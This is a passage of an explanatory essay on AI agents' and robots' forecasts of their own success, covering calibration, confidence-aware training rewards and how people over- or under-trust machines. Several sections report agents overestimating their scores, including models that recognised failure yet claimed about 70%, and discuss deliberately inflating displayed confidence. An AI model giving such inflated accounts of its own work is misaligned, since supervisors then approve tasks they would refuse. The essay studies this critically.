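Here x is the original estimate, and a and b are the numbers that best fit a record of past estimates and results. The average gap between estimates and observed success rates fell from 42 percentage points to 1, whereas the fault-finding prompt had reduced it only to 30.

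GPT's original estimates hardly separated successes from failures, and this correction can't fix that. When that is so, the best value of a is close to zero, and the curve gives nearly every task the same estimate. With a = 0 and b = −0.62, for example, that estimate is 35%, GPT's overall success rate. Like forecaster A, the corrected model is well calibrated but can't help a supervisor decide which tasks to hand over.

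The correction also depends on results from similar tasks. Suppose the same agent receives a new kind of task, at which it succeeds only 5% of the time. The corrected estimate would still be about 35%, because the record would contain no evidence that these tasks are harder. Correcting the curve again would require enough results from these tasks, and by then they would no longer be new.

A correction can work on new tasks if they are similar enough to the old ones. In the study by Suvarna and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 points on the easier benchmark. Subtracting 38 points from its average forecast on the harder one would give 25%, close to its actual success rate of 22%. But both benchmarks consist of terminal tasks, and nobody could have known beforehand that the gap would be so similar. The supervisor still has to judge which old tasks are similar enough to the new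 ones, which is the reference class problem again.

### Results for later models

Corrections can also become outdated when a developer releases a new model. *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to estimate their scores on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, without seeing its hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. The later GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its score, and on several runs its estimate was in the mid-90s when the real score was below 50%. But Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. A user who had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's estimates would have made Opus 5's estimates less accurate by doing the same.

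Even Opus 5 could be far too optimistic. On a task based on the source code of the PHP programming language, it and GPT-5.6 Sol both recognised that the work had gone badly but still estimated their scores at about 70%. Their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

These estimates of a score came after the work, so they don't show how well the later models would have predicted their success beforehand. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It found that GPT-5.5 judged whether command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench were feasible with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89. That is far better than the discrimination Kaddour and colleagues found on their programming tasks. But each figure rests on only about 70 estimates, and a task can be feasible even if the agent fails at it. The two studies also used different tasks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer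 model.

### Were the tasks new to the models?

A supervisor wants to know how well a model forecasts its success on tasks it has never done. Benchmarks may not measure this, because their tasks are often public before developers train the next model. SWE-bench tasks come from real software projects, and a model may have been trained on the same code or on the published repair. Its success rate would then be higher than on new tasks of similar difficulty. Its forecasts could be more or less accurate than on new tasks, since it might correctly forecast success on a problem it recognises, or wrongly forecast success on one that only looks familiar.

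In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to limit this problem by building tasks from five papers published in 2025, probably after the models' training data ended. They removed each paper's new method from its code and asked an agent to invent one that would beat the older methods. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded in only 1 of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the original paper's solution. The agent completed about a quarter of the smaller tasks that made up each project.

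In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi and colleagues list overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the agent's recurring faults, but their main results do not include forecasts of success. The paper comes closest to testing a true first attempt, while the studies that measured self-assessment used tasks that may have been less new. To measure self-assessment on new tasks, researchers would need to ask the agent to forecast its success on each one and repeat the test with more than five projects.

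### Why grading can reward overconfidence

One likely cause of overconfidence is how developers grade models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others right. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and scores 70 on average, but gives 30 wrong answers. A developer who chooses models by their scores will prefer the second. If graders deducted three points for each wrong answer, the second model's average score would fall to −20, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

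Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to be scored this way, so that they no longer penalise a model for expressing uncertainty. They argue that adding separate tests for false statements won't be enough, because developers will still tune their models to the many tests that reward guessing.

Better grading would not remove all errors. Kalai and colleagues show that some arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns patterns from a large body of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot infer the ones it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Better grading could still encourage the model to say when it is unsure.

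Their theory concerns false statements, not forecasts of whether an agent will finish a job. But the point about grading plausibly applies to forecasts too, because benchmarks such as SWE-bench give credit only for work that passes their tests. An agent that correctly declines a task beyond its ability scores no better than one that tries and fails.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also change the reward that a model receives during training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared the usual reward for correct answers with one that also takes account of the model's stated confidence:

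reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The second part is the Brier score for a single answer. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, a model that states 90% receives an average reward of −0.09, while one that states 40% receives 0.16. In general, if the chance is p, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating p. Since p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

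Some penalties for poor calibration lack this property. Suppose the second part of the reward were the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result. Stating 40% confidence in an answer with a 40% chance of being right would then earn about −0.27 on average. The model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would earn zero. Damani and colleagues therefore require a penalty whose size is limited, such as the Brier score.

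They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on more questions of this kind and on six unfamiliar sets, including trivia, mathematics and science. The table shows the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy.

| | HotpotQA | Unfamiliar question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53 points | 40 points |
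| Reward for correct answers only | 37 points | 46 points |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 3 points | 21 points |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, where the model answered 62% of questions correctly instead of 63% with the usual reward. On unfamiliar questions, the usual reward made calibration worse than before training, while the calibration reward roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy. It also improved discrimination on those questions, raising the AUROC from 0.54 before training to 0.68. But the remaining gap of 21 points was seven times as large as the one on familiar questions, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge much room for improvement.

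The model also stated its confidence after it had answered, so it could consider its own reasoning. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied a similar reward to an agent that forecast the result of a long task while still working on it. The agent ran on a version of the same small model that was trained to follow instructions, and it played ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step it chose an action and stated its chance of eventually succeeding. In each round of training it made six attempts at each of four tasks, and the final result of an attempt determined the reward for the confidence stated at every step.

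In a test on 64 tasks before training, the agent always put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the first step, but it succeeded in only about 20% of its attempts. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different rewards. Training reduced the gap between confidence and success over the first three steps from 28 percentage points to between 5 and 13, and raised the AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The success rate stayed about the same.

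Hathidara notes that much of the better calibration came from learning that the agent usually fails. But the higher AUROC shows that the trained agent had also learned something about individual tasks. Training raised its AUROC at the first step, before it had seen the effect of any action, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that this figure combines: recognising which tasks are likely to fail, and recognising which of several attempts at the same task is going badly. In ALFWorld, the agent showed signs of improvement only in the first, which is more useful to a supervisor deciding whether to hand over a task.

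All the test tasks were new to the agent, but they came from the game in which it had trained. Hathidara also obtained better forecasts in TextWorld, another text-based game, after training an agent there. The method therefore worked in both games, but these results don't show that an agent trained in one can forecast its success in the other. In a third setting, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded too rarely for Hathidara to tell whether its forecasts had improved. The same problem can arise with a new kind of task, because an agent that almost always fails has few successes to learn from.

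## Why do people misjudge what a robot can do?

A supervisor who doesn't trust a machine's own forecast can make one herself, based on what she has seen the machine do. People are fairly good at judging other people this way, but they both overestimate and underestimate machines, partly because a machine that does well at one task may lack abilities that any person who did the same task would have.

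### From one performance to general competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, thinks people assume that a machine that can do a task also has the other abilities of a person who can do it (*Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, Econlib interview, 2018). If someone wrote a caption for a photograph of people playing frisbee in a park, we would expect them to be able to chat about the weather, to know roughly how big a frisbee is, and to look puzzled if we said frisbees are tasty. Around 2014, Google introduced a program that could write such captions. Brooks thinks people assumed it was as competent as a human caption writer, although it couldn't answer any questions about frisbees.

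Brooks (2015) makes the same point about chess in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. Programs on ordinary laptops could already outplay any human, but they couldn't explain to a pupil why one kind of move is better than another.

The inference works for people because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can describe a frisbee game in English has usually also held conversations, thrown things and watched them fall. The captioning program learned only to match pictures with words, which it could do without any information about how far a person can throw. Similarly, a home robot may be able to grip a pan but not keep it level.

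This is another form of the reference class problem. Suppose 98 of every 100 people who can write such captions can also say how big a frisbee is, but only 5 of every 100 programs that can write them can. Someone who reads a program's caption and is 98% confident that the program can say how big a frisbee is has used the figure for people.

Brooks's examples are dated. Many current models can both caption a photograph and answer questions about frisbees, so they combine more related abilities than the 2014 program did. In his 2024 blog post *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks writes that language models cannot reason at all, which many researchers dispute. He also claims, based on his long experience in the field rather than on measurements, that people usually greatly overestimate an AI system's general competence.

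People may judge what a robot can do before they have seen it do anything. A Roomba is a flat disk, so nobody expects it to climb stairs. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks says that buyers take a robot's appearance as a promise of what it can do. A robot with a head, two arms and two hands leads people to expect human abilities. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's complaint that enthusiasm for humanoid robots repeats an old mistake "without even waiting for the performance part".

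Demonstration videos can mislead even viewers who judge only by results. Brooks points out that the videos rarely show how many takes the team needed, and that some of the robots are remotely controlled. If a robot succeeds in folding a shirt 20% of the time and its makers film ten attempts, the chance of at least one good take is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A viewer who sees only that take can't tell this robot from one that succeeds every time.

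### How trust spreads to other tasks

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), Soh, Xie and colleagues measured how people extend their trust from tasks they have watched to tasks they haven't. They recruited 32 people, with an average age of 24, on and around a university campus. In one part of the experiment, a real Fetch robot picked up and placed objects, such as a bottle or a lemon, or drove to places in a laboratory that resembled a studio apartment. In the other part, a self-driving car in virtual reality parked or drove through junctions and roundabouts.

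Each participant first sorted the tasks into easy and difficult, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do three of them. Next they watched it attempt two other tasks from the same category and of similar difficulty. It either succeeded at both or failed at both. Finally they rated their trust in it for the original three tasks again.

After the demonstrations, participants rated their trust in the household robot for the task they had watched and for tasks they had not seen. The ratings differed by an average of 0.28 points when the two tasks were in the same category and 1.78 points when they were not. For example, one participant who had seen the robot pick up a bottle of soda trusted it about equally with a can of chips because the two had similar shapes. The demonstrations also changed trust for tasks in the other category, but by less than for tasks in the same category.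 Results for the simulated car were similar.

Trust also carried over more easily from difficult tasks to easy ones than from easy tasks to difficult ones. Among people who had seen the car succeed, the gap in trust was 1.25 points for tasks that seemed easier than the one they had watched and 2.43 points for tasks that seemed harder.

These are reasonable ways to judge a person, but the experiment measured what participants believed, not whether they were right. Soh and colleagues had programmed every success and failure beforehand, so the demonstrations gave no real evidence of what either machine could do. The participants also judged similarity and difficulty from a human point of view. A person can pick up a drinking glass about as easily as a can, but a robot's depth camera may measure the distance to whatever is behind the glass instead of to the glass itself.

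The owner of the home robot could make this mistake with the soup. She has seen the robot carry plates and cups to the table many times, and carrying soup would seem like the same kind of task. It would also seem only slightly harder, because she needs only a little more care to carry a full pan than a plate. The difference is much larger for a robot that cannot keep a liquid level.

### Why a better model can do worse in use

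People make similar inferences about software. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked what happens when users send a language model only the questions they expect it to answer correctly.

They give an example with two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is better because it can answer every question the first can, and more. But a user who has seen it do advanced calculus may reasonably conclude that it can do all mathematics.

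Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The user sends the first model only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. She sends the second model all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Whether she is worse off with the second model depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $1, both models earn her $100. If a wrong answer costs $2, the first model still earns her $100 and the second earns her nothing.

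To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements in an online survey. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 types of task, including school and university subjects, law and logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to change them.

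A small language model, BERT, was trained on the survey and predicted which pairs of questions would change people's minds with an AUROC of 0.81. A simple formula that used only whether the first question was answered correctly scored 0.60. People were therefore responding to the content of the questions in fairly consistent ways.

Some of these inferences failed badly. The language model Llama-2 70B correctly calculated an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also solved a puzzle about football players swapping positions but failed another with almost the same wording. In both cases, survey respondents who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

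The researchers then compared eight language models. They used BERT to estimate people's confidence after seeing one answer, and checked whether the model in question answered the next question correctly. Their measure depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer brings a benefit of 1 and a wrong one does harm of α, it makes sense to use the model when

confidence > α/(1 + α)

So a user who considers an error nine times as bad as a right answer is good should demand 90% confidence, and one who considers it 99 times as bad should demand 99%. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, with the wrong answers weighted by α:

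score = Σ [confidence if right, α × (1 − confidence) if wrong] / Σ [1 if right, α if wrong]

A higher score is better. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Confidence the user demands | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 70B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

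GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score when a wrong answer lost no more points than a right answer gained, and the worst score when a wrong answer lost 99 times as many. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence in situations where mistakes are serious.

The table is weak evidence for this conclusion. At the 99% level, Alpaca scores only 0.013 higher than GPT-4, and the researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions. A better model can also score lower when nobody is overconfident. Suppose people know that one model gets 80% of questions right and another 40%, but can't tell which questions those will be. They state 80% confidence in every answer from the first model and 40% in every answer from the second. Like forecaster A, they are perfectly calibrated. At the 99% level, where the score depends almost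 entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers, the better model scores 0.22 and the worse one 0.60.

The score also counts people's confidence without applying the user's cut-off. For GPT-4, people's estimated confidence in answers that turned out wrong averaged about 62%. A user who demanded 99% would not rely on the model at 62%. The study therefore shows convincingly that people expect some abilities to go together when they don't, but it doesn't show how often real users send a better model the wrong questions.

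All eight models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models answer many more of these benchmark questions correctly, so the scores don't apply to them. People's expectations may have changed too, as Vafa and colleagues predicted they might once users understood language models better. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the survey with current models, and preferably observe which tasks people actually give them.

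### Following a robot that has just failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues observed people's behaviour in a well-known experiment, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), in which a robot guided them through a building before a staged fire. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), the 42 volunteers were mostly students, and a hidden researcher controlled the robot. With some volunteers the robot went into the wrong room and drove in circles, and with others it stopped and appeared to have broken down.

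A few minutes later, the researchers released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. Participants could ignore the robot's directions, but in the main experiment all 26 followed them, including the half whom the robot had just guided badly.

Even with so few people, the result is strong enough to suggest that a large majority of similar people would probably follow a robot that had recently failed under these conditions. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if everyone in a group of 26 follows the robot, the true share who would follow it could plausibly be as low as 89%. For the 13 who had seen it perform poorly, the lower limit is 79%.

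Robinette and colleagues also tried several variations. In one, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in. These variations involved far fewer people than the main experiment, so they show only roughly how common such behaviour is.

It is less clear that the participants trusted the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. The participants may have guessed that the fire wasn't real, thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment, or followed it to be polite. Students may also trust technology more than other people do. Participants declined to follow the robot only when it made a mistake during the emergency itself, and some followed it even then.

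The emergency seems to have affected people's trust in the robot. Computerworld (2016) reports that in other experiments, where there was no emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. So people can take a robot's failures into account, but they may not when they must decide quickly and a machine seems to offer a way out.

Later work, much of it by Alan Wagner, one of the original researchers, and his colleagues, complicates the picture. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) repeats the conclusion that people tend to follow an evacuation robot regardless of its earlier mistakes, but says that many factors remain unexplored. It proposes studying them in virtual reality because realistic physical emergencies are difficult to stage. *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024) still reports that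 people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't.

*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes earlier simulation experiments in which people often followed the crowd despite a robot's suggestions. Participants in the 2016 experiment may therefore have followed the robot partly because there was nobody else to follow. According to *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020), some studies find that trust rises and falls with a robot's performance, while others find that people quickly come to trust automated systems too much.

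### Refusing a machine that could do the job

The same habit of inference can make people trust a machine too little. If someone can't answer a simple question about colours, we doubt that they know any chemistry. Vafa and colleagues found that people judge language models the same way. A correct answer to a basic question about colour hardly changes people's expectations of whether the model can answer a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to change them.

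Across 10,000 pairs of questions, BERT predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. But a language model may fail an easy question because of how the question is worded and still be good at chemistry. A user who gives up on the model after one silly mistake loses help it could have given her.

Failures also affected trust in robots. One participant in the experiment by Soh and colleagues had watched a robot fail to drive around a stationary object, and concluded that it couldn't follow a moving one. The second task would be harder for a person but may be easier for a robot, because following someone can be as simple as keeping them in the centre of the camera image. In general, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

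Trusting a robot too much at first can also lead people to trust it too little later. Brooks warns that customers who expect too much of a robot because of its appearance will be disappointed and won't buy from the company again. A buyer who wanted a housekeeper may stop using the robot even if it is good at the tasks its makers designed it for.

The evidence for underuse is thinner than the evidence for overtrust. The survey and the trust experiment recorded people's beliefs but did not count the tasks they withheld from a machine that could have done them. The participants who stopped trusting the evacuation robot when there was no emergency may also have been right, since a robot that has just gone into the wrong room may well do it again. To show underuse, a study has to identify the tasks people refuse to give a machine and measure how often the machine succeeds at them.

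Such losses are easy to overlook in daily life. If the home robot drops a plate, its owner has to sweep up the pieces. If she then stops using it for plates, she will not find out that it would have carried the next fifty safely.

### Does experience correct these mistakes?

Experience with robots in general may make people more trusting of them. In Soh and colleagues' experiment, participants who reported more experience with robots tended to trust the machines more at the start. The link was weak, and it appeared only in a general questionnaire about trust, not in the ratings for specific tasks. The experiment also can't show whether the experienced participants judged the robots' abilities more accurately.

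Experts have both overestimated and underestimated machines. Wladawsky-Berger writes that researchers have repeatedly underestimated how hard it is to put AI into practical use. They have also dismissed methods that later worked. Brooks recalls that many researchers were sure backpropagation, the learning algorithm behind today's neural networks, had no future. In both cases, researchers were predicting the progress of a whole field, which is harder than judging whether a particular robot can carry a pan.

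Practice with a particular robot should help more, because the user sees how it performs. But she sees results only for the tasks she hands over, so practice can correct her overtrust and leave her undertrust unchanged. Suppose she believes that her robot has a 90% chance of loading the dishwasher correctly and a 40% chance of watering the plants without a spill, when the real figures are 70% and 90%. If she hands over only tasks that she thinks have at least a 75% chance of success, she will soon notice that the robot often fails with the dishwasher. But she never asks it to water the plants, so her estimate for that task stays at 40%.

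Experience with a robot corrects overtrust only if failures are common enough to notice. After thirty trips without an accident, the owner will probably feel sure of the robot, although its failure rate could still be almost 10%. Her confidence may then spread to tasks that seem similar, as it did in the trust experiment, including ones the robot has never tried.

Experience can also mislead people when someone they can't see is helping the machine. In 2024, Brooks wrote that remote staff were assisting San Francisco's driverless cars every couple of minutes. A passenger who had taken a hundred smooth rides would have been judging the car and its remote helpers together. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners make a smaller version of this mistake when they lift the robot out of a corner and then think it cleaned the room by itself.

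A user can learn how well a robot does the tasks she doesn't normally give it by letting it try some of them when a failure would do little harm. The owner could let the robot water a plant on the balcony, where a spill doesn't matter. If three or four such trials all went well, they would cast doubt on her estimate of 40%, since a robot that succeeded 40% of the time would manage four in a row less than 3% of the time.

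## Do people decide better when the robot reports its confidence?

The owner could run low-risk trials to learn what her robot can do, but these take time. The robot can report its confidence before the first attempt. Whether the report improves her decision depends on how accurate it is, how she understands it, and what she would have done without it.

### From the robot's estimate to the person's decision

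Norton and colleagues divide the process into four stages: the robot assesses itself, the robot communicates the result, the person works out what the message means, and the robot interprets the person's response. In their example, a robot has to pick up a bin of screws. It estimates a low chance of success and tells the supervisor, "I am unlikely to pick up the bin without dropping it." She doesn't understand why, so she asks, and the robot recognises from her question that it should give more detail.

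An error at any stage can change the decision. If the home robot has a 60% chance of carrying the soup safely, and its owner allows only tasks with at least a 75% chance, she should refuse to let it carry the soup.

| Stage | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The robot's model leaves out sloshing, so it estimates 90% | She allows the task |
| Communication | The robot estimates 60% but reports "good confidence" | She takes this to mean at least 75% and allows the task |
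| Understanding | The robot reports 60%, but she thinks "failure" only means arriving late | She accepts the lower figure and allows the task |
| Interpreting the response | She pours out half the soup, which raises the chance to 85%, but the robot repeats its 60% | She carries the pan herself, although the robot could now do it |

A person's error can also cancel out the robot's. An owner who habitually subtracts 30 percentage points from her robot's forecasts would turn a mistaken 90% into the correct 60%. Researchers therefore have to measure what people decide as well as how accurate the robot's estimate is. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) likewise recommends evidence about people's behaviour over evidence about their attitudes.

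### Approving or cancelling a delivery

Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment with 255 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant supervised the doughnut truck on randomly generated maps and authorised or cancelled each delivery. Some received a verbal version of the truck's score for expected outcomes, its score for solver quality, or both. A control group received neither.

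Participants earned more money for each delivery that they approved and the truck completed. They paid a heavy penalty if the motorcycle gang caught the truck and a light one if they cancelled the delivery.

The group that received both scores completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups, though Israelsen and colleagues don't say how many more. This group also trusted the truck slightly more. The researchers consider the small size of this increase a good sign, because the deliveries were difficult and a large increase might have meant that any report reassured people.

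The experiment's conditions made accurate reports easier to produce, because the deliveries took place in a simple simulation of the kind of world the truck's model describes. The model could have left out little. The experiment shows that people can use a good report, but it doesn't show that a robot can produce one for a new task in a real city.

### Taking over the controls

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid and could switch at any time between driving it themselves and letting it drive itself. Falling into a crater ended the task, and debris could push the robot onto a neighbouring square while it was driving itself. The screen showed only the ground near the robot and the areas it had explored.

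Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-level scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, the report came from 100 simulated runs of the task. For others, the program chose it at random. Every participant also did tasks without a report. The researchers varied the robot's driving too. It followed its best policy for some participants and made about half its moves at random for others.

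Participants began each task with 5 bonus points, which counted towards their pay. They lost all 5 for failing, 3 for giving up, and 0.1 for each move by hand. Driving 30 squares by hand, roughly the length of the grid, left them with 2 points, the same as giving up at the start. If they let the robot drive the whole way, they kept all 5 points if it succeeded and none if it failed, so this was the better choice only if the robot's chance of success was above 40%.

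Participants failed significantly less often with reports based on simulations than with no report. They also gave up more often when they had a report, perhaps because they took it as a warning that the task was hard. The researchers describe the effect as moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the usual formula, applied to their test results, gives about 0.15, which is small. The quality of the robot's driving had a larger effect, 0.35.

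When the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence, participants did more of the driving themselves, and they tended to do so even when the report was random. The researchers left random reports out of their test of failure rates, so the study doesn't show how many failures such reports cause.

The simulation-based reports also gave participants information they could not see on the screen, because the simulations used the whole map. A supervisor who knows the ground as well as the robot does might gain less from them. If the researchers used the same simulations for the robots that moved at random, those robots' reports would have been too optimistic.

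In a second paper that year, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) also report an online navigation study in which a robot's self-assessment led to better performance and better choices about when to rely on the robot. Trust increased too, whereas in the other paper the increase was too small to be statistically significant. According to Israelsen and colleagues, this study also compared calculated reports with random ones. The two papers are so similar that we shouldn't treat them as fully independent evidence.

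Israelsen and colleagues cite similar findings from work with a physical robot. But *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes the part of that work that involved a human supervisor as a small demonstration. The experimental evidence that robots' confidence reports improve decisions therefore comes mainly from short simulated tasks.

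### What readers infer from an answer

Language models usually answer in sentences, and readers have to infer from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and his colleagues compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read them. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, according to Steyvers's university, UC Irvine (2025).

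The researchers measured two gaps between people and the model. The calibration gap is how much further people's confidence in the model's answers is from its actual accuracy than the model's own confidence is. The discrimination gap is how much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model is 55% sure of one answer and 95% sure of another but writes both in the same assured tone, the reader can't tell which one to check.

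According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The experiments had 301 participants.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence worked better. It narrowed both gaps for all three models tested, though the evidence for a smaller discrimination gap was very strong in two experiments and weaker in the third. People's confidence still generally had a larger calibration error than the model's own. The researchers found these improvements by applying their rule to responses they had already collected, and did not test how people would respond after using a model that always worded its answers this way.

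Matching a forecast's wording to the model's confidence also passes on any error in that confidence. If an overconfident programming model's forecasts were worded this way, a supervisor would understand the forecasts correctly and still approve too many tasks.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

People can still make good use of an inaccurate confidence report if they know how it is inaccurate. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an online experiment on whether people can learn this from experience. Participants judged an AI's assessments of a visual task without knowing how accurate the AI was. The best rule was to trust the AI when its confidence was above 50% in the standard condition, and above 75% in an overconfident condition. In a reversed condition, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

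If the owner knows that the reports are reversed, she can learn as much from them as from the standard ones. But to discover the reversal, she needs to see many reports together with their results. She has no results for carrying soup, and a correction she learned from plates may be wrong for liquids.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI when it appeared more confident than it should have been. One possible reason is that people otherwise ignore too much of its good advice.

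Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time. When the AI states 80% confidence, she follows its advice on half the questions, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and her accuracy is 70%. If the AI instead states 95% and she follows it on nine questions out of ten, her accuracy rises to 78%. Now suppose that on a new kind of question the AI is right only 40% of the time, while she is still right 60% of the time. Stating 95% instead of 80% then lowers her accuracy from 50% to 42%. Overstating confidence helps only if the AI is better than the person, and on a new task nobody has yet established that.

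The 2025 paper adjusts calibrated forecasts using prospect theory, which holds that people making decisions under risk give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. By a standard estimate from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, people treat a 90% chance roughly as if it were 71%. To make them act as if the chance were 90%, the display would have to show about 99%.

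The researchers found that their adjustment improved people's decisions, but it makes the displayed confidence deliberately wrong. A supervisor who compares it with a fixed threshold will approve tasks she meant to refuse, and one who counts failures will conclude that the system is overconfident.

### Numbers, words, reasons and demonstrations

When a robot reports its confidence as a number, a supervisor can check it against results and compare it with a threshold. But people don't always act on the number. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with AI systems, and an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, while the quality of its explanation made a substantial difference.

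People may also respond to a number mainly when it is reassuring. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) compared a self-driving car that displayed its exact confidence to pedestrians with one that showed hesitation in its movement. Displaying the figure increased trust and made people feel safer, particularly when confidence was high. That is a benefit only if the car's confidence is justified.

Words are easier to take in, but their meaning depends on where the designers set the cutoffs. In their 2022 grid experiment, Conlon and his colleagues used "very good" for the top eighth of the confidence scale, but in their 2024 work it covered the top quarter. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.8 was therefore "good" in the first and "very good" in the second. A supervisor who moved from the first system to the second would see a better label for the same score.

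Ordered categories may still work well if people know what they mean. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites a study in which displays with ordered levels of uncertainty better helped people use a model appropriately. A robot could also give both a category and a percentage, for example "fair: about 60%".

A robot that explains why it is unsure gives its supervisor something to act on. Norton and colleagues give the example of a robot that reports that it has no experience with screws of a certain size. If the home robot said it was unsure because the pan was heavy, the owner could pour out some of the soup. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which explanations of where and why an AI might fail improved people's decisions more than general explanations of its reasoning. It also cites evidence that people rely on AI less blindly when they have to engage with an explanation before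 deciding.

Reasons in favour of an answer can have the opposite effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then read an explanation. The researchers told them the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

| | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 49.8% | 48.8% |
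| Average confidence rating | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's prediction had substantially improved people's accuracy, but the explanation only made them more confident. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as before, they would have done much better by always accepting its answer.

Participants who were more confident in their initial answers were also less likely to adopt a conflicting recommendation. Each extra point of confidence reduced the odds by about 42%. For example, if someone who rated her confidence at 3 would change her answer half the time, someone who rated hers at 4 would do so about 37% of the time. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a similar result from a study of 249 people. Those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject good advice, so a robot's report can fail because the person misjudges herself.

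A physical robot can also show what it can't do. It might try to lift the pan a centimetre and put it down again. Norton and colleagues cite research in which repeating such movements at a fast or moderate speed helped people understand what the robot was trying to do and why it couldn't. The owner would not need to interpret a percentage. But lifting the pan would not show her whether the robot can turn without spilling. The robot would have to spill the pan to demonstrate that failure fully, and this would cause the accident she wants to avoid unless the pan held cold water.

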